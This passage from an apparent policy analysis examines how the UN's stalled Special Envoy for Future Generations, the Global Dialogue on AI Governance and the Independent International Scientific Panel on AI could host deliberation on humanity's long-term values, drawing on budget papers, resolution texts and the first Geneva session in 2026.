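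Other verbs are stronger than "take note". When the Assembly "decides" to hold a meeting or create a body, the UN has to do it. When it "requests" something of the Secretary-General, he has to act on it, and his staff can ask for the money to do so. In paragraph 32, governments decide to hold the review meeting in 2028, but they only take note of the Envoy.

The UN's budget papers are consistent with this reading. On 21 September 2024, the day before the vote, the Secretariat told governments which paragraphs would cost money. It listed ten in the Pact, five in the Compact and only one in the Declaration, apparently for the 2028 review. Eight months later, Guterres asked for money for the Envoy's office in the *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). The *Proposed programme budget* lists several other requests arising from the Pact in a table of new and expanded mandates, each with a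 reference to resolution 79/1. It lists the Envoy's office in a separate table, "Other changes", with no reference to any resolution.

The neutral phrase does not forbid an appointment either. As Hale and colleagues point out, the Secretary-General has the authority to appoint the Envoy, so he could have done so immediately after the summit. The Envoy could then have given speeches, published reports and invited people to meetings on the Secretary-General's authority. But the Envoy could not have claimed that 193 governments had asked for this work, and would have needed the Assembly's approval for money from the regular budget.

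Supporters tend to read more into the paragraph. The signatories of the SOIF letter ask governments to help "fulfil the vision of paragraph 32(a)", and Tilbury, one of the signatories, counts the Envoy as one of the Declaration's two concrete deliverables. Under the Assembly's own definition, however, governments neither expressed a vision in that paragraph nor promised to deliver anything.

### A forum to go with the Envoy

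Hale and colleagues proposed pairing the Envoy with a UN Forum on Future Generations, where governments would meet regularly and to which the Envoy could report. Their paper dates from April 2024, when diplomats were still negotiating the Declaration. The Forum resembles the commission that Guterres had asked for a year earlier, but Hale and colleagues explain more fully what such a body would do.

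Governments would learn from one another at the Forum by describing the laws and institutions they had tried. Specialists would brief them on emerging risks and powerful new technologies, and governments would report on how they were implementing the Declaration. They could also develop common approaches and send statements or recommendations to the Assembly or other UN bodies, but the Forum would make no binding decisions. It would concentrate on issues that cut across several organisations' responsibilities or that no existing organisation covered.

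The Oxford paper has no rules on membership. It mentions countries, "stakeholders" and experts, but doesn't specify who could speak or who would choose the speakers. Guterres's version had a longer list of participants, including national and regional institutions for future generations, companies, civil society, local authorities and young people.

Hale and colleagues were flexible about how to create the Forum, and suggested several routes:

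- Governments could repurpose the idle Trusteeship Council. This would have given the Forum the highest rank, but Guterres had already reported in 2023 that the idea "did not find favour among Member States".
- The Assembly could set up a subsidiary body, or a separate council like the Human Rights Council.
- A few interested governments could start an informal group and let it grow into something more official.
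- Governments could widen the mandate of the High-level Political Forum, the UN meeting that follows progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. Those goals run to 2030, so governments will have to decide what that meeting is for afterwards.

Whichever route governments chose, the authors also wanted future generations to become a permanent item on the Assembly's agenda.

Only the informal group resembles anything governments have since done. The Group of Friends of Future Generations already exists, though it has no mandate from the General Assembly. Using the High-level Political Forum would avoid the need for a new institution, which many states resisted creating in 2024. However, delegates go there to report on goals they have already agreed on.

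The Forum would have had several features of a good convener. Governments would have returned to the same subject year after year, with outsiders present, and could have passed their conclusions to a higher body. The part of its mandate about gaps was the most promising for deliberation on long-term values. No UN body has the task of discussing what humanity should ultimately aim for, so a government could have argued that the subject belonged to the Forum.

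The proposal's aim was narrower, however. Governments would cooperate on "strategies and data to protect the needs and interests of future generations". Guterres did use the word "deliberating" for his commission, but its members would have deliberated on how to apply the Declaration's principles. WFM Canada, the Canadian branch of the World Federalist Movement, campaigns for stronger global institutions. Its *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations* stressed another use, a forum that would receive the Envoy's evaluations of how policies affect later generations, above all where humanity's survival is at risk. All three versions assume that people broadly know what would be good for future generations and need to organise to provide it. Governments would have had to expand the mandate to include discussion of what humanity's ends should be.

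### From Hamburg to "temporarily on hold"

Civil society groups had wanted Guterres to appoint the Envoy before the summit, but he waited until governments had adopted the Declaration. He then seemed ready to act quickly. In October 2024 Guy Ryder, the Under-Secretary-General for Policy, told the Hamburg Sustainability Conference that Guterres intended to make the appointment "in the coming weeks". By 5 November the news site PassBlue was discussing possible candidates. Its article *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) took the announcement as a sign that the UN was moving fast, and noted that no official shortlist had circulated.

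No envoy was named afterward. According to IISD, the Secretariat asked for about $8.5 million to spend on the Pact in 2025, none of it for the Declaration, and governments approved $2.9 million in December 2024. Guterres launched the UN80 reform initiative on 11 March 2025.

The Secretary-General's proposed budget for 2026, dated 28 May 2025, included $1,062,800 for the Office of the Special Envoy for Future Generations. The UN would have created two posts and moved three more from voluntary funding to the regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory contributions. The request was less than 0.03% of the $3.7 billion total, but the UN was short of cash. By the end of April, governments had paid only about half of what they owed for the year, the lowest share in seven years, and the Secretariat was trying to hold back about $600 million of spending to avoid defaulting.

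Governments rejected the post in June 2025. The fullest account is Adam Day's October 2025 article for IPI Global Observatory, *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*. Day, of the UN University's Centre for Policy Research, attributes the decision to "the Member State–led budgetary committee" and adds that the proposed 2026 budget no longer included the position. Tilbury's account uses nearly the same words. Neither names the committee or gives its reasons.

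The Secretariat set itself a deadline of 31 July 2025 to prepare terms of reference and a budget for the Envoy. Its tracking page marks this work as completed, with both documents ready "for consideration when relevant". But the page lists the appointment itself as "temporarily on hold" because of the reforms and the UN's finances, pending further decisions by member states, including in UN80.

In September Guterres sent governments a revised 2026 budget that proposed cutting spending by 15.1 percent and posts by 18.8 percent compared with 2025 (UN, *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026*, 2025). The Assembly adopted a $3.45 billion budget on 30 December (IISD, *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*).

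Governments had meanwhile set up a working group, led by Jamaica and New Zealand, on how the UN creates and reviews mandates, and the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution on 31 March 2026. *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (Dodds, 2026) reproduces its text. Governments that propose a new mandate must now circulate a short concept note giving the reasons for it, its likely cost, a timeline and the part of the UN that would lead the work. A government that wanted the Assembly to endorse the Envoy properly would therefore have to prepare such a note, but the Secretariat's finished papers should cover much of it.

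When Tilbury reviewed progress in August 2026, the post was still on hold. She hopes that the Group of Friends and the planned network of UN focal points can revive it before 2028, so that governments do not spend their review meeting on "an unfulfilled promise". The choice of Envoy will probably fall to the Secretary-General who succeeds Guterres in January 2027. The terms of reference will still be there, but paragraph 32(a) does not oblige the successor to use them.

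### Why governments refused

These accounts do not record the committee's reasons, which have to be inferred from what governments and budget experts said about related matters. The obvious reason is money, since it is awkward to create even a small senior office while abolishing nearly a fifth of the organisation's posts.

Fear of duplication probably played a part too. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), an expert group that examines the UN's spending requests for the Assembly, had reviewed the Pact's costs in December 2024. Its *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) repeatedly advised against new posts on the grounds that existing staff could do the work. The committee opposed all ten new posts that Guterres wanted for his digital technology office. The Envoy would have been open to the same objection, since the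 UN already has a Futures Lab, a Youth Office and staff who work on foresight.

Some governments also objected on principle. The Group of 77 had asked for the Envoy's removal from the Declaration as early as 2022. At the mid-2025 session of the Committee for Programme and Coordination, where governments review the UN's work plans, Russia insisted that officials may carry out activities in support of the Pact only at the request of interested states. It also dissociated itself from references to implementing the Pact and its annexes, according to a draft UN report (2025). These remarks concerned the Pact in general, but under Russia's rule an Envoy could hardly have raised the interests of future generations in a negotiation unless a government had requested it.

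### The case for appointing one anyway

Day calls the refusal "a mistake that should be reversed". He thinks that UN80 has no purpose beyond saving money, and that an Envoy could give it one by asking what kind of organisation would best handle the largest risks to humanity over several generations. Governments have also given the UN thousands of tasks over the decades, and Day argues that an Envoy could help them decide which to keep. The Envoy could do this by applying the UN's common principles on future generations, along with tests of long-term impact like those used in Wales and the Netherlands. He points out that cutting human rights work or disaster response may save money now but cost far more later. He also hopes that an Envoy would open up a secretive process by insisting that officials consult small countries and young people.

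Day admits that an Envoy could not resolve the divisions between the great powers, create money or directly influence the budget negotiations. His second argument has the further difficulty that anyone who ranks the UN's tasks has to judge how much human rights matter compared with disaster relief or peacekeeping. A government whose favourite programme ranked low would soon ask who had authorised the ranking. Citing paragraph 32(a) would be a weak answer, although Day writes that the UN "has already agreed on" the role. Governments have also now done part of the reform he wanted the Envoy to guide, through the mandate resolution of March 2026.

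Day's argument is useful for a deliberation on long-term values, though, because it shows that governments cannot avoid the subject by discussing only efficiency. To choose between programmes, they need some view of what the UN is for. An Envoy who drew attention to this would be doing advocacy, which might create some demand for deliberation.

In a later article, SOIF reports that philanthropic funding is available for the post, though it does not name the donors, and that there is genuine interest among member states. By then, more than 70 organisations and 150 individuals had signed its letter, many of them working in this field. The first signatories include the present and former commissioners for Wales and the three people who wrote the Oxford paper.

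The UN has funded an envoy this way before. In 2021 Guterres appointed an Envoy on Technology, whose office had received about $5.3 million in voluntary contributions by November 2024. According to ACABQ's list of donors, the European Union gave the most, at $1.8 million, followed by a private charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, at $1.5 million. Part of the office's job was to facilitate discussion between governments, companies and civil society. Governments then agreed in the Compact to build on the office, and its successor, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, took over six of its posts on the regular budget. An appointment that Guterres made on his own authority thus led to a permanent UN office with a modest convening role.

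The comparison has limits. Governments wanted help with digital technology and were negotiating a text on it, but they have already turned down a budget for future generations once. Private money is also more of a problem for an office that claims to represent everyone who will ever live, because those people can't complain if donors influence its priorities. If SOIF is right that donors are ready, Guterres could have appointed an Envoy at no cost to the regular budget, so lack of money does not fully explain the delay. He chose to wait for member states, most likely because he needed their goodwill for UN80.

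### An Envoy in office

If the next Secretary-General appoints an Envoy on the terms already written, the mandate would be to support the Declaration. The Declaration contains no invitation to discuss what humanity should value, so a formal deliberation on that question would exceed the mandate. The Envoy would still have a good reason to raise the question, because future people cannot yet say what they want. A careful Envoy might therefore want to ask a wide range of people what later generations could come to value before speaking in their name. The terms of reference leave room for a report or seminars on this, at least until a government objects.

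The Envoy would have better contacts than most UN officials, with access to government delegations, UN agencies, national commissioners and parliamentary committees. Some of these have useful experience, such as those in Wales, which has held a national consultation on the future. Religious organisations have also shown some interest. The Jesuit European Social Centre and the Baha'i International Community's representative to the UN both signed the SOIF letter. However, the Envoy could only invite people, and the governments that found the post unnecessary would be the hardest to attract. Ordinary citizens have no role in any of the eight tasks.

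Those tasks don't specify a method, which is partly an advantage. An Envoy could hold small private meetings, let participants answer one another and invite them back a year later, none of which is easy in the Assembly's hall. But the Envoy is supposed to side with future generations. Participants who thought that the needs of the living should come first, or that people owe nothing to the unborn, might reasonably doubt that they would get a fair hearing. The Envoy could reduce this problem by letting someone else chair the meetings.

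With five posts and about $1 million a year, the office could run a few such meetings, but not a worldwide consultation. In 2024 the Secretariat asked for $24,500 just to issue one 8,500-word report in the six official languages. The office might not last either, since the UN's tracking page describes a centre of leadership that is needed "at least until" concern for future generations has become routine across the system. That could take a long time, but the office would have no reason to plan for anything like the long reflection.

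Guterres suggested that the Envoy could report to the Assembly every year. The Assembly would then regularly hear the conclusions of any discussion, but governments would not have to respond to them. The Oxford Forum would have helped, because its members could have debated the Envoy's report and sent recommendations to the Assembly. Without it, the next fixed occasion is the 2028 review meeting. An Envoy appointed in 2027 could contribute to the Secretary-General's report for that meeting and ask governments there to reconsider a forum.

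## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In June 2025 governments refused to fund an Envoy, but two months later they agreed by consensus to create the Dialogue. It is the only new body from the summit whose main job is to bring people together to talk, so it is the most likely of them to convene deliberation on long-term values. But the mandate governments gave it sets development as its purpose.

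### From Objective 5 to resolution 79/325

Under Objective 5 of the Compact, governments promised to improve the international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity. Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts he convened in 2023, had recommended a scientific body and a regular policy dialogue, and governments took up both ideas. The UN's website describes the Dialogue as a space for governments and stakeholders (companies, universities, campaign groups and others outside government) "to deliberate on today's most pressing AI challenges". That is a narrower subject than humanity's long-term aims.

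The Compact left the details to later talks, led by diplomats from Spain and Costa Rica. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, consultations began on 17 January 2025. Governments went through the first full draft five times, and four revisions followed by mid-July. The Assembly adopted the final text as resolution 79/325 on 26 August.

Paragraph 4 of the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) establishes the Dialogue as a platform for governments to discuss international cooperation, share good practice and hold open discussions on AI governance. These discussions are "with a view to" helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to closing digital divides, the gaps in access to technology between and within countries. Reading this purpose as applying only to the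 open discussions would do little to widen the mandate, because sharing good practice is even further from a debate about ultimate aims. The Sustainable Development Goals also run only to 2030, the year of the Dialogue's fifth session.

Governments then listed seven subjects that the discussions include:

- (a) safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- (b) gaps in capacity, meaning the skills, computing power and access that developing countries lack
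- (c) the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- (d) whether different countries' approaches to governing AI can work together
- (e) human rights
- (f) transparency, accountability and human oversight
- (g) open-source software, open data and open AI models

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside another UN meeting. Its programme must include a plenary with a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. Military uses of AI are outside its scope. The Secretariat must support the Dialogue from existing resources, and donors may help if their contributions are public.

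Each session ends with a summary that its two co-chairs draft. Governments do not have to approve the summary, so the co-chairs could report an unusual idea that some governments disliked. For the same reason, the summary does not commit any government to anything.

### What the drafts changed

The table compares the adopted text with two drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the second revision from 4 June and the fourth from 17 July.

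| | June draft | July draft | Adopted in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sustainable Development Goals and digital divides | The same | The same |
| Subjects | Six | Seven, with open-source software, data and models added | Seven |
| Capacity | Two words, "capacity gaps" | Training, computing power and access to AI for developing countries | As in July |
| Result after two sessions | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" |
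| Who leads that work | Not stated | The diplomats in charge of the review | The co-chairs of the second Dialogue |
| Stakeholders' part in the result | Not stated | They could endorse the declaration | They could contribute beforehand |

The Dialogue's purpose did not change over the summer. The additions to its list of subjects mostly concerned development, which the Group of 77 had also put first in the talks on the Declaration. In another paragraph, governments stressed that the Dialogue's work should help countries build AI capacity.

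The planned outcome changed more. In June the plan was only for a chapter in a document written by others. By July governments were to negotiate a declaration that any stakeholder could endorse, so a university, a church or an AI company could have put its name to a UN text. In August the declaration was dropped, "negotiations" became "consultations", and stakeholders were again only to give advice.

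Losing the declaration was only a modest loss for a deliberation on long-term values. It would have covered priorities for governing AI, and governments would probably have negotiated it line by line until no one objected to anything in it, whereas consultations can be looser. Losing the open endorsement mattered more, because it would have given people outside government a formal part in the outcome.

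### The widest openings in the text

A chair who wanted to discuss long-term values would start with paragraph 4(c), which covers the "ethical" and "cultural" implications of AI and has the same wording in the June, July and August texts. The subject seems to fit, because ethics includes the question of what is worth wanting. An opponent would argue that the word "implications", read strictly, limits the paragraph to AI's effects on people and their cultures and so excludes humanity's aims.

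In practice it is hard to discuss one without the other. At the first session Alar Karis, the president of Estonia, worried that small nations will lose their languages if young people find it easier to use AI in English. Whether that loss would be bad depends on what a language is for and how much its survival matters compared with other things. A discussion of cultural implications will reach such questions if somebody presses for them.

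Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and they "identify the main topics". The resolution does not require them to get anyone's approval, so two ambassadors could put "What should AI ultimately be for?" on the programme. They would have to connect it to the purpose clause, perhaps by arguing that governments will soon need to decide what comes after the present development goals.

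After consulting widely, the first co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, made a cautious choice of four themes: AI's opportunities and implications; bridging AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. The United Nations page on the themes matches each one to parts of paragraph 4, and together they cover all seven subjects and add no others.

Paragraph 4(c) was the only one of the seven to get a theme to itself, but two descriptions of the session left out the paragraph's ethical dimension. The session's title on the UN's transcript website lists only the social, economic, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions. The omission may be a slip, because the same heading goes on to quote 4(c) in full. However, Rasheed Khan, a technology entrepreneur who co-chaired the session, also left out ethics when he introduced its five "lenses" as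 social, economic, cultural and linguistic, technical, and environmental. The environment is not in the resolution's list.

The other opening is in paragraph 8, under which the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. They must take the earlier summaries and stakeholders' contributions into account. The result goes "to further discussions" and to a high-level review of the Compact in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

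A "priority area" is a subject that deserves attention, so governments can agree on one while disagreeing about what to do. They could list "whose values AI systems should reflect" as a priority far more easily than they could agree on the answer. A single such line would be the first UN text to call for the discussion, and later co-chairs could cite it. But only governments take part in the agreement, and any government that considers the subject settled or its own business could keep the line out.

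### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before a yearly AI summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a notice from a civil society alliance, reports over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The service probably counted registrations, since the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the opening ceremony that more than 4,000 people had registered.

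Governments spoke in turn from a list. Each country had three minutes, and heads of state and speakers for groups of countries had five. A timer ran on the screens, and the microphone switched off automatically when the time was up. *Setting the Scene*, an unofficial United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, lists 29 government speakers on the first morning. The delegate from Uruguay was speaking for the Group of 77 and China when her microphone switched off mid-sentence.

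Even so, there was not enough time for every delegation to speak. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, eTrade for all's copy of the first day's programme, shows two hours for government statements and one for stakeholders. The second day's programme had another hour and a half for governments. At three minutes each, the 163 delegations would have needed more than eight hours. The organisers invited those who did not get to speak to email their statements.

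Stakeholders had even less time. Before the first panel, the co-chairs gave five speakers from the floor three minutes each. Participants had been discussing how to protect young people, and Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth organisation, asked everyone aged thirty or under to stand. She counted ten or fifteen. A speaker for a network of cities complained that local governments had no part in the discussion. In one of the morning's few direct replies, a co-chair asked to react "very briefly" and said that nobody had been excluded.

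The last of the five, from a children's charity, asked the panel what duties funders and vendors should have to ensure that AI systems are locally owned and still running in ten years. The moderator then asked the panellists her own questions. One panellist, the founder of a data company working with the government of Barbados, spoke about local ownership, but in answer to a question about communities.

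In the session on paragraph 4(c), panels alternated with statements from the floor, and governments took turns with stakeholders. This format was more balanced than the plenary's, and panellists sometimes responded to each other's points. But speakers still had to register in advance, and the microphones still shut off automatically.

The co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

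1. AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging implications, so its opportunities must be weighed against its risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
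4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform".

None of the four points mentions long-term aims, future generations or whose values AI should serve. The word "ethical" appears once, in the phrase that the co-chairs took from paragraph 4(c). In the fourth point, the co-chairs meant coordinating existing approaches to governing AI, though the point would encourage anyone who wants the UN to act as a convener.

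### Whose values, and for how long?

Speakers did raise these subjects, usually in a sentence or two. In the opening plenary, Luc Frieden, the prime minister of Luxembourg, came closest to the central question. He said that AI is neutral about values, so it is up to people to choose how to use it "and for what ends". He then listed those ends as human dignity, democracy, human rights and sustainable development. The president of Georgia wanted AI systems to match human values, without saying whose, and to help with humanity's hardest philosophical questions.

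Speakers mostly invoked future generations as a reason for urgency. The United Arab Emirates' minister for AI told the plenary that today's decisions are for "all generations that are to come". Costa Rica's minister said responsibility to coming generations is one of the things that make people human. Near the end of his speech, Guterres warned that people alive now may be the last who can decide how humans and machines will live together. This is very close to the fear of lock-in, but the four priorities he had set out earlier were safety, human rights, capacity and transparency about AI's environmental impact. Nobody in the opening plenary proposed discussing humanity's long-term aims or mentioned the Declaration on Future Generations.

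Many speakers treated values as already settled. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the UN University, said the UN finds its values in its Charter and in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a panellist on the second day called human rights law the "common normative framework" that AI governance needs. Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University of China, said a consensus on ethical principles for AI already exists. He had turned about ten such principles into ninety more detailed points and questioned language models on them. The models scored about 98 percent at first, but only 58 percent when he asked each question in a hundred different ways. Zeng took this as a sign of how far the models fall short of the consensus, and did not question the consensus itself.

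Other speakers treated values as belonging to each culture. In the session on paragraph 4(c), Gabon's digital minister said that Western culture and values largely shape AI, and recommended local and regional versions of it. Sri Lanka's envoy wanted systems that recognise "local value systems", traditions and farming practices. Both remarks are in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, another automatic transcript. Earlier, the prime minister of Eswatini told the plenary that AI must not narrow the world to a single understanding of progress, identity or values.

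Neither view leaves a reason to deliberate together, since one holds that human rights law has settled the question and the other that each culture answers it for itself. The two views conflict wherever a local tradition is at odds with somebody's rights, and this conflict would be a good place to start a real discussion. The prime minister of Eswatini came close to raising this conflict when he asked for respect for different "normative traditions" and, about a minute later, for algorithms that adhere to human rights. Nobody had the chance to ask him what should happen when the two conflict.

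Two other panellists raised the question of who decides. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an organisation that tests AI systems, said there is no greater power than "the power to define what is good and bad". Marwala said that governing AI means striking balances, for example between transparency and security, and asked who decides where each balance lies. Both came close to a question about values, but Chowdhury went on to recommend independent testing bodies and Marwala to call for new kinds of algorithm. The moderator, Whitney Baird of the United States Council for International Business, remarked that the field needs philosophers as well as engineers.

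The organisers did not encourage such questions. Khan asked speakers in his session to "bring us specifics", because he thought practical mechanisms were lacking, not principles. The moderator of the session's second panel promised the audience "no more principles". This emphasis was reasonable late in a long day, and ministers may well need mechanisms more than philosophy. But the session was on ethics and culture, which made it the most natural place in the programme to discuss principles.

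### How much of a dialogue?

Before the session, Camelli and de Mooij of New York University warned organisers not to reduce it to "two days of scripted national statements". Their paper, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), calls the Dialogue an informal, non-negotiating format for exchanging practices and reviewing evidence. Panels and thematic sessions took up much of the two days, so the event was more than a series of scripted statements. But panellists also had only a few minutes each, and mostly used them to present their own work.

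At the end of July, five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the session "an important start", but found that governments and stakeholders had few opportunities to engage directly and that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. Their proposals include help with visas, clearer roles for chairs, and a way to contribute for people who cannot attend or do not get to speak. They also asked the Secretariat to confirm speakers properly and to make any changes to the panels at least two weeks ahead, which suggests some confusion in the preparations.

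Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab are more critical in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). They welcome the months of consultation before the Dialogue, in which more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Their main complaint is that the Dialogue "remains exactly that: a dialogue", with no authority to turn talk into commitments. They argue that researchers and campaigners have documented many of AI's harms for years, so another place to describe them is of limited use.

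This objection is strong for harms such as AI-generated sexual images of children, where almost everyone agrees on the aim and the difficulty is getting companies and governments to act. It is weaker for questions on which people have not yet heard each other's reasons. Aneja and Gupta themselves ask the Dialogue to separate issues that "still require further deliberation" from harms that are already well documented. Long-term aims belong in the first group. But most of the pressure on the second session will be for action. When the moderator of the first panel asked for one concrete outcome, Marwala's answer was to "move from talk to action". A co-chair who offered more discussion of humanity's purposes could expect some impatience.

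They also argue, more fundamentally, that the Dialogue rests on the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, so that a country without it simply has a deficit to make up. This is a view about what is good for people, and governments wrote it into the purpose clause, where they ask how AI can contribute to development but not whether it should spread. A few speakers in the session on paragraph 4(c) disputed this view. Jamila Venturini of the Latin American group Derechos Digitales said it was "just not true" that AI is inevitable. Diana Mosquera, who runs an AI organisation in Ecuador, said that people can still choose what kind of AI they build and for whom.

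Nobody ruled these remarks out of order, and the limit on military subjects was no stricter in practice. In his opening speech, Guterres acknowledged that the Dialogue concerns civilian AI, then called for a ban on autonomous weapons. A Brazilian ambassador recalled later that day that everybody had clapped. Participants can evidently raise almost anything for three minutes, but the organisers decide whether anyone replies.

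### New York, May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. The Panel's next annual report will inform the discussions. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies will take over coordinating the preparations from the telecommunications union and UNESCO.

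UNESCO's partial withdrawal may matter a little for discussions of values, because UNESCO has worked on the ethics of AI longer than any other UN agency. Gill, who heads the office taking over, said the office would keep working with both agencies. Pairing the Dialogue with the neighbouring event keeps it close to the development goals, as governments intended.

Williams and Cha have a larger job than their predecessors because they must also lead the consultations on common understandings. Camelli and de Mooij want the first two sessions to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes on topics such as testing the most advanced models, access to computing power and compatible regulation. Civil society groups want red lines, public reporting and the environment on the agenda, and the UN Environment Programme's chief digital officer has also asked for the environment to be included.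 Long-term values would be one more request among many, with no obvious sponsor, although the co-chairs can still choose them as a topic.

The coalitions recommend that the new co-chairs attend the Internet Governance Forum, an older UN meeting that is open to all kinds of participants and falls between the two sessions. Aneja and Gupta would like recurring regional meetings with funding and a mandate to shape the Dialogue's priorities. Such meetings could give people time to think between sessions, since the two days in May are too short for that.

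### What the co-chairs could and could not do

Williams and Cha could hold a session on what people ultimately want from AI without a new Assembly resolution. Paragraphs 4(c) and 7 give them enough latitude, provided they present the session as part of AI governance and nobody with influence objects. Questions about humanity's future that have little to do with AI, such as whether to settle other planets, would not fit. Speaking for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, Zambia said in Geneva that the Dialogue should keep to its mandate. Russia's deputy foreign minister, also in Geneva, called for rules that respect non-interference in states' internal affairs, the principle his government had invoked against the Pact.

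The Dialogue attracts a wider range of people than most UN meetings. Google's head of research and the founder of Alibaba Cloud both sat on panels in the session on paragraph 4(c). The most serious gap is the United States government, which Aneja and Gupta describe as "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue. China's minister told the plenary that his country supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, and invited everyone to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a Chinese ambition to build alternative institutions. A discussion of whose values AI should serve would be much less useful if the governments of the two leading AI powers discussed the question elsewhere. Ordinary citizens attend only if they belong to an organisation, and there is still no Envoy to speak for future generations.

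The method of discussion is the easiest part to improve. In the resolution, governments fixed the two days, the plenary and the themes, but they did not require three-minute speeches. The co-chairs could circulate written statements beforehand, divide people into small groups and ask each group to answer an objection.

The UN already runs a slower process than the Dialogue, a working group on data governance with 27 members from governments and 27 from outside. Its chair, Ambassador Guilherme Patriota, told the Geneva session that the group had met six times and had a first draft of its report. The members had not yet agreed on how countries' data systems should work together, but they had had time to find out that this didn't require identical laws. A similar group on values and AI would probably achieve more between the Dialogue's sessions than the Dialogue can during them, but the resolution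 doesn't provide the members, staff or budget it would need.

The Dialogue is short of both money and time. Camelli and de Mooij point out that governments gave it no new funds from the regular budget, so it depends on donors and on staff that other parts of the UN can spare. At two days a year, ten years of sessions would add up to at most twenty days, and participants would spend much of that time on subjects other than long-term values. The Assembly may also decide at the Compact's review whether to continue the Dialogue on its present terms.

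The co-chairs must take stakeholders' contributions into account in their consultations, but they do not have to say what they accepted or why. Their summary and any common understandings go to the review, where governments may use or ignore them. If a group of citizens or religious leaders sent the Dialogue its conclusions about humanity's long-term aims, the co-chairs might mention them briefly in the summary.

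## The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

Governments created the Panel in the same resolution as the Dialogue, but the two have nearly opposite strengths and weaknesses. At the Dialogue in Geneva, people could raise almost any subject but rarely got an answer. The Panel's forty members have spent months arguing with one another over the wording of a report, but governments have told them not to make recommendations, so they cannot rule on what humanity should value. They could still usefully report what people value, and what would follow from acting on it, without taking a side.

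### A report without recommendations

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asks the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. It may add thematic briefs when its members think it necessary. Its two co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

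The Panel's mandate covers only "existing research". If nobody has asked people in Chad what they want from AI, the Panel can point out the gap, but surveying them is outside its mandate.

The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They first answered governments' questions on 19 June 2026, shortly before their first report came out, and do not seem to have done so again since. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, Bengio said that a panel that made recommendations "would be very quickly politicized" and would struggle to stick to the evidence. He left the "preferences and values and choices of different countries" to the Dialogue. This division of labour is sensible in principle, but values got little attention when the Dialogue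 met less than three weeks later.

Several governments wanted recommendations anyway, though India and Switzerland did not. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable" ones, and China's delegate hoped they would be practical. The European Union and Britain asked how the Panel, without exceeding its mandate, would tell governments that its findings clearly called for action. Bengio told the EU that members had kept this limit in mind throughout their work, but he did not explain where they set it.

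### Forty members and a contested vote

Secretary-General Guterres launched an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them, and Guterres then recommended forty people to the General Assembly. The resolution required outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. It allowed at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees.

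The Panel's forty members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They serve in their personal capacity until February 2029. Most are AI experts, but Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel also includes physicists, philosophers, doctors, lawyers and economists. One of the philosophers, Mark Coeckelbergh of Belgium, writes on the ethics of technology. This mix is reasonable for assessing a technology, but a deliberation on what humanity should value would also need historians, religious thinkers and many people with no special expertise.

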